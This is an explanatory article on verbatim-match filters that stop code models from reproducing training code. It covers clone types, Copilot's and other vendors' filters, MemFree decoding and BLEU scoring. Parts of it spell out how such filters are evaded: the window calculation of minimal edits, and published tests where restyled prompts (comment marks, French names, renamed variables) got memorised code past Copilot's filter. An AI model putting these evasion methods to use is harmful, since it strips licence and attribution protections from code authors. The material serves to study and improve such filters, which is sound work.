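# Verbatim Output Filters on Code Models and the Copies They Miss

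## Code models, copied code and the four types of clone

A code model is a language model trained on source code to write or complete programs. A programmer types the start of a function, or a comment describing it, and the model continues from there one token at a time. A token is a unit of code such as a keyword, a name or an operator, though language models use their own, often smaller, units. The training text comes largely from projects that programmers publish in public repositories. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues note in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) that model developers now also train on users' coding sessions.

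Some of what a code model writes is copied from its training data, word for word or nearly so. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to each next token in the training files, and for a licence header that appears at the top of thousands of files, this amounts to storing the header. Duplication is a well-documented cause of memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which models trained on unfiltered text produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated text. Larger models also memorise more. According to *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026), copying may occur when the prompt closely matches the text that originally surrounded the passage. A programmer working with a popular library could easily write such a prompt by accident.

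Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tried to extract as much training data as they could from StarCoder2, a code model with a public training set. They took 1,000 passages of Java that each had more than three duplicates in that set, gave the model up to 250 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The largest version did so for 54.9% of the test passages. Because the passages were duplicated and the prompts came directly from the training files, this figure is probably close to a worst case and a poor guide to ordinary use.

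People want the copying stopped partly because it can break open-source licences, which allow reuse on conditions. Many require that the author's notice stay with the code, and "copyleft" licences require that programs built on the code carry the same terms. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that even training sets advertised as free of restrictively licensed code contain some. A programmer who accepts a copied suggestion sees neither the licence nor the author's name and can break the terms unknowingly. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, regard the missing credit as unfair regardless of the licence.

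Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* that code models can also leak email addresses and API keys (the passwords one program uses to log in to another). They add that firms hesitate to contribute private code for this reason, although more than 80% of contributions on GitHub, the largest host of repositories, come from private repositories. Private code can still enter a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection. A filter that compares output with public code doesn't protect the owner of that private code, because the code is not in its index, so it mainly helps with the licence and attribution problems.

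### Memorisation, filters and their errors

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training examples, shown when it can reproduce them. Salerno and colleagues use a standard formal definition, in which a passage *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if a *k*-token string *p* directly precedes *s* in the training data, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* and made to choose the most probable token at every step. One stray space in the output fails this test, so they treat the result as a lower bound on memorisation. Xiong and colleagues' survey gives a looser definition, approximate memorisation, which counts the edits that separate the output from the original, divides by length, and accepts anything under a chosen threshold.

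A match does not prove memorisation under either definition. Some code is so conventional that any competent programmer, or model, would write it. Meeus and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the code being tested. In one of their tests, the trained model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions nearly verbatim, and the reference model completed 1.2%. Most of the apparent copying would have happened without training on those functions, either because the reference model's training data contained near-identical code from elsewhere or because the code was predictable.

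A verbatim filter blocks or labels model output that contains a long exact match with indexed code, regardless of what caused the match. A near-match filter also catches output that is similar to indexed code but not identical.

Some products, including GitHub Copilot, offer both blocking and labelling. Blocking withholds the suggestion, while labelling shows it with a note of where the matching code occurs and, ideally, under what licence, so that the programmer can give credit or decline. Labelling is arguably better for a permissively licensed snippet, since the licence requires only a notice, but it is useless for a leaked password. A wrongly blocked suggestion is lost work, while a wrong label is a small nuisance, at least until there are so many that programmers stop reading them.

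Two rates describe how well a check performs:

- recall = copies flagged ÷ all copies
- false positive rate = non-copies flagged ÷ all non-copies

Suppose a model makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 100 are copies, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 90 of the copies but also flags 99 of the 9,900 other suggestions, so more than half of its alarms are false. When copies are rare, even a small false positive rate can make a large share of the alarms false, which is the main obstacle to loosening a filter so that it catches more copies.

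Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing every copy in the code. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the example of a small program with 1,244 functions, which has on the order of a million pairs to inspect. Researchers can instead plant known copies, often made by applying typical edits automatically, and count how many a tool finds, but the result then depends heavily on which edits they chose.

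The user's intent also matters. An ordinary user may receive an altered copy by accident, because the model has fitted a memorised passage to the names already in the user's file. Another user may want a particular piece of protected code and try to get it in a form that the filter lets through. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured something close to this difference on three open language models. Prompts that quoted the start of a training document produced 4 to 57 times as much near-verbatim text as ordinary sentences did. But in three of four pairings of model and training corpus, the models reproduced about as much, or more, with no prompt or a single common word as they did with the quoted openings. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates. These were general models given artificial prompts, so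 the ratios may not carry over to a coding assistant.

Accidental copying can still count as plagiarism. In *Towards a Definition of Source-Code Plagiarism*, Cosma and Joy (2008) surveyed British academics who teach programming and proposed a definition under which a student can fail to acknowledge a source "intentionally or unintentionally". Intent matters a lot for the design of a filter, though, because users who copy by accident don't try to evade it. For them, the filter only has to handle the changes that models make by themselves.

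### The four types of clone

Programmers copied and adapted code long before code models existed, and researchers call the resulting pairs of similar fragments clones. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) sets out four types, the first three based on similar text and the fourth on similar function. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies these types to the training data of code models, arguing that anyone could evade a purely verbatim definition by reformatting the code.

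The sample function below, in Python, averages the values in a list that lie between two bounds and returns `None` if there are none.

```python
def mean_between(values, low, high):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if low <= v <= high:  # bounds included
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else None
```

**Type 1.** The fragments are identical except for whitespace, layout and comments.

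```python
def mean_between(values, low, high):
  total=0
  count=0

  for v in values:
    # skip anything outside the limits
    if low<=v<=high:
      total+=v
      count+=1
  return total/count if count else None
```

The indents are narrower, the spaces around the operators are gone, there is a new blank line, and a different comment appears in a different place, but the program's tokens are all the same. Changes this slight can still defeat a crude comparison. Roy and Cordy give an example in a language with braces, where moving a brace to the next line makes a line-by-line match fail even after comments and whitespace are removed. In Python, indentation has meaning, so a tool cannot simply discard all of it.

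**Type 2** clones have the same syntactic structure but may also differ in names, types and literals (values written directly into the code, such as `0`).

```python
def band_average(readings, floor, ceiling):
    acc = 0
    n = 0
    for r in readings:
        if floor <= r <= ceiling:  # bounds included
            acc += r
            n += 1
    return acc / n if n else None
```

Here each name has the same replacement throughout. Roy and Cordy call this a parameterised clone, which is a subset of Type 2. Their definition of Type 2 does not require consistent renaming, and it allows changes that alter what the program does. In their example, a line that adds 1 to a variable becomes a line that adds 5. Starting `count` at 1 instead of 0 in the sample function would also give a Type 2 clone, though it would return wrong averages.

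**Type 3.** The copy has gone through further modification: statements changed, added or removed, on top of any differences of the kinds above.

```python
def mean_between(values, low, high):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    seen = 0
    for v in values:
        seen += 1
        if low <= v <= high:  # bounds included
            total += v
            count += 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
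    return total / count
```

Two new lines keep a tally, `seen`, that nothing uses. Three lines replace the last line of the original, with the same effect. The names are unchanged here so that the other edits stand out, but a Type 3 clone may change them too.

**Type 4.** The fragments perform the same computation through different syntax.

```python
def mean_between(values, low, high):
    kept = [v for v in values if low <= v <= high]
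    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else None
```

This version replaces the loop and both running totals with a list of the values within the bounds, then divides the list's sum by its length. The answers agree, though the last digit may differ for decimal numbers. Roy and Cordy's example shows a larger difference, with one fragment computing a factorial with a loop and the other with a function that calls itself.

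A Type 4 clone need not be a copy. Roy and Cordy say that two programmers may have written the fragments separately, and many programmers asked for this average would write something like the three-line version without having seen the original. Gurioli and colleagues leave Types 3 and 4 out of their tool for tracing generated code to its source, because such a fragment may be a transformation of one source or a generalisation over many. They think the link to a single source is strong enough to be worth reporting for the first two types.

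The border between Types 3 and 4 is vague. Svajlenko and Roy call the first two types well defined and the other two "fuzzy" because researchers accept the wording but disagree about how much textual similarity a Type 3 clone must keep and how much functional similarity makes a Type 4. A common solution is to set a threshold. Li and colleagues describe one based on the share of unchanged lines, and Svajlenko and Roy mention 70% as the most common similarity threshold among clone detectors. The Type 3 version above keeps seven of the original's eight lines, or 88%, but those seven lines make up only 58% of the copy's twelve. The pair would therefore pass a 70% threshold only if the share is measured against the original.

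Defining the types by kind of edit does not help much either. Svajlenko and Roy list replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop under Type 4, but in the sample function that edit would change only a few lines, which looks much more like Type 3. Experts do not settle such cases reliably. Roy and Cordy report an experiment in which three experts disagreed over more than 60% of the clones a tool had found. A recall figure for "Type 3 clones" is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold behind it.

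Clones have no agreed minimum length. Tools typically set it at 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens. The sample function has 8 lines and 42 tokens (counting punctuation but not indents or line breaks), so some tools would consider it and others would ignore it as too short to be meaningful.

### Trivial transformations

The clone types describe how much two code fragments differ, but not how hard it is to turn one into the other, which matters more when judging whether a filter is easy to evade. A transformation is trivial if it keeps the program's behaviour and can be made without understanding the program.

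Joy and Luck (1999), in *Plagiarism in Programming Assignments*, made a similar distinction for student work. Lexical changes are those a text editor could in principle make, such as changing comments, formatting or names. Structural changes, such as replacing one kind of loop with another or reordering statements, require the knowledge needed to parse the program. They are also easy to get wrong. Joy and Luck's own example of reordering operands changes `x < y` to `y >= x`, which gives a different result when the two are equal.

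The Type 1 version of the sample function clearly meets the definition. So does the Type 2 version, which a few find-and-replace commands would produce, provided that they also update any code elsewhere that uses the old names. A Type 2 clone with a changed literal generally does not meet it, because its behaviour differs. The Type 3 version fails because splitting the last line required some understanding of what that line does. Its other change, adding a tally that nothing reads, requires only an unused name, so a copy with that change alone would pass. The Type 4 version also fails, because its writer had to know the function's purpose.

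Joy and Luck could treat that last kind of change as a minor worry because, they argued, a student would need about as much time to radically restructure a program as to write one from scratch, and so had little incentive to try. They tested this by asking two postgraduates skilled in Pascal to disguise a program from their detector. Neither managed it without substantial changes that required a good understanding of the solution.

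That argument depended on how much work a rewrite took a person, and a capable code model does most of that work. It can turn the eight-line loop into the three-line version in seconds, even if the user has read neither. The transformation is still not trivial, because it requires a working understanding of the program, but the user no longer needs that understanding. Models can also produce such rewrites without being asked. Meeus and colleagues found that models reproduced the behaviour of 0.3% to 3.4% of selected training functions in restructured code that textual comparison missed.

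## Exact matching and how deployed filters use it

A verbatim filter usually runs after the model has written a suggestion and before the programmer sees it. MemFree decoding, a research method, instead checks each token as the model chooses it. GitHub has published more about its Copilot filter than other large vendors have about theirs. The clearest account is by Ryan Salva, a GitHub vice president, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. The filter removes all whitespace and compares suggestions of more than about 150 characters with an index of public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, it discards the suggestion and tries the model's next one.

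### The steps of an exact match

Removing whitespace turns the sample function into a single string of 138 characters, which begins `defmean_between(values,low,high):total=0count=0`. Any copy that differs only in spacing, indentation or line breaks gives the same string, even if it behaves differently. For example, moving `count += 1` one level to the left, out of the `if`, would make the function count values outside the bounds as well, but the string would not change. This does little harm, because the version with the broken indent is still copied code.

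This step leaves comments in place, so the longest string that the Type 1 version of the sample function shares with the original is only 60 characters, from `def` to the colon after `values`. A filter that also removed comments would compare two identical strings.

The window is the length of text that has to match. With a window of 150 characters, a 400-character suggestion contains 251 overlapping windows, starting at characters 1 through 251. Scanning billions of files for each one would take far too long, so the textbook method uses hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a passage, which is always the same for identical passages and almost never the same for different ones. The operator hashes passages of public code in advance and stores each hash with the code's location. When a suggestion arrives, the filter hashes its windows and looks up the hashes, which takes about as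 long for a billion files as for a thousand.

GitHub does not say in its public descriptions whether Copilot works this way, but Copilot probably uses something similar. When GitHub announced an updated filter in 2023, it said that a search had to cover billions of files in 10 to 20 milliseconds.

An ordinary hash carries no information about similarity. If one character in a window changes, the new hash is unrelated to the old one, and the lookup fails just as it would for a completely different program.

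If the lookup finds a match, the product either blocks the suggestion or labels it. Copilot's label for an accepted inline suggestion is a log file entry that lists the address of each matching file and the licence, if GitHub found one.

### Copilot's filter from 2022 to 2026

GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022 as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. Later that year, in *Preview*, a post about features planned for 2023, GitHub acknowledged that blocking did not suit every use. It promised a list of repositories containing similar code, sortable by licence or date.

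That feature, code referencing, entered a private beta in August 2023. Users could choose between blocking a match and seeing where it came from. GitHub reported at the time that fewer than 1% of suggestions matched public code, mostly in empty or nearly empty files. It almost never saw a match in existing projects with plenty of surrounding code. The matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences, so a label may give the programmer a list of possible sources but no clear author to credit.

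GitHub attributes the clustering to the model's reliance on the prompt, which in an existing project leads it to customise suggestions to the code already there. The model may copy less in such projects, or it may still copy but adapt the names to fit, and an exact match would miss those copies. The 1% figure covers only long exact matches, so the rate of copying could be higher.

Code referencing later became generally available, first in Visual Studio Code. GitHub's current documentation also lists support in JetBrains editors, Visual Studio, the GitHub website and the Copilot cloud agent. It still gives the match rate as under 1% of suggestions.

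In 2022 GitHub described a test on suggestions of 150 characters or more. Its current settings page instead describes a check on suggestions "with their surrounding code of about 150 characters", and says that Block mode hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". If the surrounding code counts towards the 150 characters, a short suggestion that completes a long copied passage could now trigger the filter, whereas the 2022 rule would have let it through.

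### What the filter does not check

Copilot labels an inline suggestion only if the user accepts it unchanged. GitHub says Copilot does not check code the user has written or suggestions the user has altered, so renaming the variables in an accepted suggestion does not trigger a second check.

The index covers only public GitHub repositories, so it excludes private repositories and code hosted on other sites. The models are trained on a wider range of sources, which Salva describes as publicly available text and code, including public GitHub repositories. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions acknowledges that a suggestion may match code in the training set, but the filter searches only the index, so a model could reproduce a function from another site without the filter finding a match.

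The index also lacks the newest code, because GitHub refreshes it every few months. Code that its owner deleted before GitHub built the index may be missing too, even though a model trained earlier could have memorised it.

The largest gap is in agents, which carry out a whole programming task by writing files and running commands. In February 2026 GitHub extended labelling to its background agent, then called the coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent does not support Block mode, so matching code goes through even if a customer has chosen Block. The agent's session log highlights the match, but a colleague who reviews the finished change without opening that log would not learn of it.

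GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes the same limitation in two other products. Copilot CLI, which works from the command line, may output matches or near matches even when the policy is Block. Spark, which builds web applications from a description, may do the same, and it gives no reference to the original. The filter is therefore weaker in the products that write the most code with the least supervision than in the editor, where the programmer reads suggestions one at a time.

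### What GitHub has not published

Several details that decide which copies the filter catches are missing from GitHub's documents or differ between them.

Salva's descriptions of the filter differ on the unit of comparison. His account of the data pipeline says the filter compares characters after removing whitespace. *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, his guide to the product's safeguards and legal cover, describes a comparison of lexemes (tokens) with a threshold of 65 or more, "about 150 characters". That is 2.3 characters per token. The sample function averages 2.9 without its comment, so similar code would need about 190 characters to reach 65 tokens. The function has 42 tokens and 138 characters, which is below both thresholds, so a strict version of either rule would let through even a perfect copy of it on its own.

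It is also unclear whether the filter counts the 150 characters before or after removing whitespace. The sample function has 223 characters with its spaces and line breaks, enough to qualify. A sample log from GitHub suggests that whitespace counts. It shows a match on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in printing numbers with some replaced by words. The first piece of matching code is 89 characters long without whitespace and about 165 with it, so it reaches 150 only if whitespace is included. This is weak evidence, because the log may be a made-up illustration or show only part of the match. Another example in the same documentation begins in the middle of a `for` statement, which suggests that the filter compares running text or tokens rather than whole lines or functions.

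GitHub also does not say whether the filter ignores comments. A filter that compares tokens might well ignore them, since many tools discard comments when they split code into tokens. The Type 1 version of the sample function would then be an exact match, but it would not be if the filter compared characters.

The most important omission is the meaning of "near match". The phrase may refer only to differences in whitespace, which the filter has ignored since 2022, or it may mean that the filter tolerates a few changed tokens. In the second case, Copilot has a near-match filter, and a calculation based on a strict 150-character rule understates what it catches. The log doesn't clarify which meaning is correct, because it uses the words "similar code" for every match.

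### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google say they match

Microsoft offers a check called protected material detection for code through a service that screens the output of any language model. GitHub says the check uses GitHub's code-referencing interface, so it is probably closely related to Copilot's filter. In the Microsoft blog post *Protected Material Detection for Code now in Preview*, kenarcher (2024) writes that the check flags code if "a significant portion" of it matches public code on GitHub, but gives no number for that portion. Customers can block flagged code, label it or turn the check off.

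Microsoft warns that the index behind its check is current only through April 6, 2023, so the check will miss any code that first appeared on GitHub in the past three and a half years. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* for the feature gave the date as November 6, 2021.

The current version of that Microsoft guide includes a sample request containing a small game flattened onto a single line, with a stray word at the start and no quotation marks around the title of the game's window. The sample response lists five repositories. If the response is genuine, the check ignores line breaks and accepts a match on part of a program, because the files in those repositories would need the quotation marks to run.

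Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its hosted OpenAI models says that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes, but without filtering. The response then includes an error message, which the customer's software has to look for.

Amazon's wording is looser. *Using code references*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer provides a reference when a suggestion is "similar to publicly available code". AWS's *Amazon Q Developer FAQs* uses "similar" in one answer and "closely matches" in another. Neither page specifies how long or how similar a match must be. The wording suggests a near-match filter, but it could equally describe a filter that looks for exact matches to part of a suggestion. Amazon also says that a reference identifies the source the assistant used to generate the code, which a match alone cannot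 establish.

Users of Amazon Q Developer can block suggestions that carry references. These suggestions are on by default in most editors but off by default in Kiro, Amazon's newer coding tool. Kiro's *Code references* describes the setting as a box that allows the tool "to generate code with references", so leaving it unticked seems to withhold the code itself, not just its label.

Google's description is the closest to a verbatim filter. According to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, the assistant cites a source when it "directly quotes at length" from it, such as open-source code. Google does not say how long a quotation has to be or what the assistant compares its output with. Users can block cited code in Visual Studio Code by setting the option "Recitation: Max Cited Length" to 0, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist code features overview*. The name implies that higher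 values would allow cited passages up to some length, but the page does not explain them or give the unit.

Of these companies, only GitHub publishes a threshold, so we can estimate roughly how much a copy must change to get past its filter, but not the others'.

### The length of the window

Suppose a filter looks for any exact match of 150 characters, and a copied function is 599 characters long without whitespace. Changing characters 150, 300 and 450 leaves four unchanged runs of 149 characters each, so the filter finds no match even though the copy is 99.5% identical to the original.

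A text of *n* characters contains ⌊*n*/*w*⌋ non-overlapping windows of length *w* (the brackets mean rounding down). Each window needs at least one change, and changing every *w*-th character leaves no unchanged run of *w* characters. For a 599-character function and a window of 150, the minimum is three changes. A 600-character function would need four, because three changes would leave an unchanged run of at least 150 characters.

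This is an idealised calculation, not a test of any product. It assumes a strict rule with no allowance for near matches, and it ignores whether the code still works after the changes. It also depends on perfect spacing, because only one of the about 36 million ways to pick three characters out of 599 defeats the filter. If the changes fell at random, it would take 11 of them to have a better than even chance of defeating it.

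Unlike a random single-character edit, a real edit such as renaming a variable changes every place where the variable occurs, which tends to be throughout the function. In the sample function, renaming `count` alone changes four places and leaves no unchanged run longer than about 53 characters.

An obvious response is to shorten the window. The table gives the fewest one-character changes that would hide the 599-character function at several window lengths. It also shows whether a strict filter could flag two short pieces of code with nothing around them. One is the sample function. The other is an example from GitHub, a line of JavaScript that starts up the React web library:

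`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

| Window (characters) | Fewest changes that hide the 599-character function | Flags an exact copy of the sample function (138 characters)? | Flags the React line (62 characters)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | No | No |
| 150 | 3 | No | No |
| 100 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

GitHub says the React line appears verbatim in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to write that step. A filter with a 60-character window would block it every time, even though the programmer who needs it has copied nothing that anyone would want credit for.

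Even the current window catches some code of this kind. GitHub tells users to test labelling by letting Copilot complete a function called `fizzBuzz`, because the usual answer matches public code. Shorter windows would flag more such code, but GitHub's match rate of under 1% applies only to its own setting, so we can't use it to estimate how fast false alarms would rise.

Shortening the window also helps little against renaming. The Type 2 version of the sample function, with every name replaced, shares no run longer than 16 characters with the original, and that run is mostly the comment. A window short enough to catch it would flag a large part of all code. To catch renamed copies without flagging so much other code, a filter has to change what it compares, for instance by ignoring names.

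A filter could use a shorter window and exempt any passage that appears in many repositories. This would let the React line through. But it would also exempt a licensed function that hundreds of projects have copied, and models are most likely to memorise duplicated code.

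## Tests of verbatim filters on renamed and reformatted code

The window calculations assume that Copilot's filter needs an exact match, which GitHub has never clearly confirmed. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to get altered copies past the filter. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022). They turned on the option to block matching code in Copilot, which then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub.

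### Commented-out and renamed copies

The researchers' main example was the "fast inverse square root" from the video game Quake, a short C function that approximates 1/√x. It uses an unusual constant, `0x5f3759df`, which another programmer would be very unlikely to choose independently, so any output that contains it is almost certainly a copy. When the researchers asked Copilot to continue the function in its original form, the filter stopped the output partway through.

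Changing the style of the code around the cursor also got copies past Copilot's filter. When the prompt used Python's comment mark, Copilot wrote out the entire function word for word with that mark in front of every line. The function was in C, which doesn't use that mark for comments, so the output would not compile unedited. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot continued in French, and the filter again let the function through.

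Without whitespace and comments, the original function is 174 characters long. The version with a mark on every line shares no run with the original longer than one line, or 26 characters. The French version shares no run longer than about 54 characters. Both runs are far below 150 characters, so a rule requiring an exact match of that length would miss both versions, as Copilot's filter did.

The French version also has a different last line, which multiplies the result by the input and so returns an ordinary square root instead of an inverse one. The function's name in that test lacked the "r" for "reciprocal", so the model may have adapted the ending to fit the name. Ippolito and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but it would make the output a Type 3 clone that still computes a meaningful result.

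The researchers got the same results with a second function, a version of quicksort. Copilot stopped when given the original text to continue, but kept going when the surrounding code used comment marks, French, capital letters or an underscore before each name. Quicksort appears in textbooks, so this is weaker evidence of copying than the Quake function, although Copilot also reproduced some of the explanatory comments.

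These tests help clarify what GitHub means by a "near match". Ippolito and colleagues reprint the product's FAQ from the time, in which GitHub promised to check for "matches or near matches (ignoring whitespace)" and to include the surrounding code. The similar wording on today's settings page therefore goes back to 2022 and is not a sign that GitHub has since made the filter more tolerant of differences. In 2022, at least, "near match" evidently did not cover a handful of changed names, and it may have meant only differences in whitespace.

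Changing only the whitespace could get a copy past the filter, although the FAQ said the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspected that the model was replacing tabs with spaces, and say they could verify this by adding tabs to the start of each line of the Quake function.

Ippolito and colleagues call such prompts plausible, and a French-speaking programmer might well use French names. But few people would start typing a famous Quake function with translated names, so the tests show what the filter could miss, not how often it missed copies in ordinary use. The researchers changed the style of the function's opening, and the model applied that change to the rest, which disguised the copy.

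### Near copies from unmodified prompts

Copilot also produced near copies that passed the filter when nobody had altered the prompt. The researchers gave it passages that occur many times in the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text and code, and let it continue. They show three examples:

- a notice from the GPL, a copyleft licence, with a misspelled word and some words in the wrong case
- a list of imports from an Amazon programming library, with one name garbled
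- a list of network constants, with different whitespace between the names and the values

The first two changes look like mistakes, and a mistake can get a copy past the filter even if the model has no tendency to evade it. Because Copilot moves on to the model's next suggestion after a match, the filter may remove a perfect copy and let through one with a typo. This selection effect probably explains some of the examples, though the researchers did not test for it.

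They report finding "several" such cases but not how many prompts they tried, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with GitHub's figure of under 1% for exact matches. They also took their prompts from heavily duplicated text, so the prompts were not typical.

The researchers also tested whether general language models without a filter could restyle memorised text. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences and counted how often the next 50 words the models produced closely matched the real text.

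| Style of the prompt | Original GPT-3: licences continued closely (of 42) | GPT-3 version 2: licences continued closely (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 30 |
| Every space doubled | 8 | 25 |
| All lower case | 14 | 25 |
| All capitals | 1 | 13 |

The output followed the style of the prompt. The second version of the model did this much better than the first, although the two were reportedly the same size. This suggests that models get better at restyling memorised text as they improve, which would make verbatim filters less useful over time. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only two versions of one model and licence texts are among the most duplicated documents.

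### MemFree decoding

Since neither Copilot's training set nor its filter was open to inspection, Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter filter of their own and tested it on a model with public training data. They call the method MemFree decoding. It works while the model is writing, and in their main experiments it stops the output from containing any stored 10-gram, meaning a run of ten of the model's tokens. For each new token:

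1. The model ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
2. The program joins the top candidate to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram.
3. If the 10-gram is in the store, the program sets that candidate's probability to zero and tries the next one.
4. The first candidate that doesn't complete a stored 10-gram becomes part of the output.

A filter that checks only whole suggestions can miss a copied passage if the output later diverges from the original. MemFree catches the passage at its tenth token and keeps the new parts of the output. A filter that rejects whole suggestions may return nothing if the model gives a memorised passage very high probability.

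The store is a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that can be used only to check whether an item belongs to it. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program checks the positions that the same hash functions pick. Every stored 10-gram has all its bits set to 1, so if any bit is 0, the 10-gram was never added. If all are 1, it is probably in the set, but other 10-grams may have set those bits by chance, so the filter sometimes reports a match for a 10-gram that was never added.

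The size depends on the number of items, *N*, and the false positive rate that the designer accepts, *p*:

bits = −*N* ln *p* ÷ (ln 2)²

At the 1% *p* used in these experiments, this comes to about 9.6 bits per 10-gram, regardless of token length. The filter for the Pile took up 1.6 GB with only repeated 10-grams and would have taken 40.5 GB with all of them. By the formula, those sizes correspond to about 1.3 billion and 34 billion 10-grams. Leaving out rare 10-grams loses little because models mostly memorise duplicated text. A single processor core did 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

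The program does a lookup for every token. With a false positive rate of 1%, a completely original passage of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of at least one needless substitution if the errors are independent. The second most likely word is usually fine in prose, but in code it could be the wrong bracket or variable.

Stock phrases cause another kind of false alarm. The researchers ran the filter on the model answers for several standard language tasks. Among summaries of US bills, 89% contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often part of the name of a law. Across most tasks, however, only 1% to 3% of 10-grams were blocked, and the Bloom filter's own errors account for about 1%. The researchers suggest using longer n-grams or leaving out documents that nobody minds the model quoting. They did not test programming tasks, where fixed phrases such as the React line are common.

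### Counting near copies with BLEU

To measure what MemFree left behind, the researchers needed a score for near copies. They mainly used BLEU, which other researchers devised to compare machine translations with human ones. It combines the shares of the output's 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that also occur in the original:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*₃, for example, is the share of matching 3-grams, and *b* is a penalty for output shorter than the original. An exact copy scores 1. The researchers counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

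They first applied this rule to models with no filter, repeating an earlier experiment that had counted only exact copies. They found up to twice as many memorised passages. A verbatim filter would have let all the additional ones through.

They warn that the threshold may both overcount and undercount, and that a person might not recognise every passage above it as a copy. They therefore advise against simply using it as the rule for a filter, which could produce many false positives. They are more confident in the appendix, where they say that all the examples they examined above 0.75 were unambiguous copies and that some below it were copies too. They do not say how many examples they read, so the warning in the main text seems the better guide.

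For code, undercounting is the larger problem. The table compares several versions of the sample function with the original, using BLEU scores calculated on program tokens, excluding comments.

| Version of the sample function | Unchanged tokens (of 42) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 version (new layout and comment) | 42 | 1.00 |
| `count` renamed | 38 | 0.77 |
| `count` and `total` renamed | 35 | 0.60 |
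| Type 2 version (every name replaced) | 25 | 0 |

The copy scores just above the threshold with one variable renamed and well below it with two. The Type 2 version scores zero because it has no run of four tokens in common with the original, and BLEU multiplies the four shares together. A language model's own tokens would give different scores, but a new name would still count as a new word. BLEU is therefore better at finding text with a few typos than code that someone has renamed throughout, which it detects poorly. The doubling that Ippolito and colleagues measured probably leaves out many renamed copies.

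### What MemFree left behind

The main experiment used GPT-Neo, open models trained on the Pile, in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers took 30,000 passages from the Pile, grouped by how often each occurs there. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage, had them generate 50 more, and compared the result with the real continuation. The Bloom filter held every 10-gram that occurs at least ten times in the Pile.

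MemFree stopped nearly all exact copying. Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly, compared with only four when the filter was on. The filter did not contain those four because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

Similarity fell by much less. Larger models produced continuations closer to the original without MemFree, but with it the average BLEU score stayed at around 0.6 for all sizes. That is a real reduction, but the sample function with two variables renamed also scores 0.6, and most programmers would call that a copy. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree raised the score by more than 0.1.

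MemFree lets near copies through because it blocks as little as possible. Suppose a model has memorised a passage perfectly and the filter contains all of it. MemFree blocks the first token after the prompt, because that token completes a 10-gram with the nine before it. The next nine tokens can follow the original, since the substitute has broken the run, and the eleventh is blocked. A 50-token passage therefore needs only five substitutions, at tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, and the other 45 tokens (90%) can be identical to the original. In practice, most outputs needed fewer than five substitutions.

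The substitutes also tend to be close to what they replace. When a model has written most of a memorised sentence, it gives the highest probability to the original next word, and the next most likely options are often the same word capitalised, its plural, a synonym or a misspelling. The researchers' examples include "Wildlife" turning into "Wildife" and "claim" into "claims". Blocking a token doesn't remove the passage from the model's memory, and the text before the next word is still almost entirely the memorised passage, so the model will probably return to it.

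A small substitution in code can be harmless or can break the program. One output, a table of hexadecimal constants, scored 0.93. It was missing a space, and one constant had the suffix `UL` instead of `U`, which doesn't change its value. In another output, from an Android app, MemFree blocked the end of the method name `finish` and the model wrote `finishing`, so this near copy probably doesn't work.

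A model might also carry a forced change through the rest of a function. If the filter blocked `total` at its first appearance in the sample function, the model might choose `acc` and would then need to write `acc` everywhere else to keep the code correct, so a single blocked token would produce a renamed copy. Ippolito and colleagues did not test for this. GPT-Neo may have been too weak to keep names consistent reliably, but current code models do so easily.

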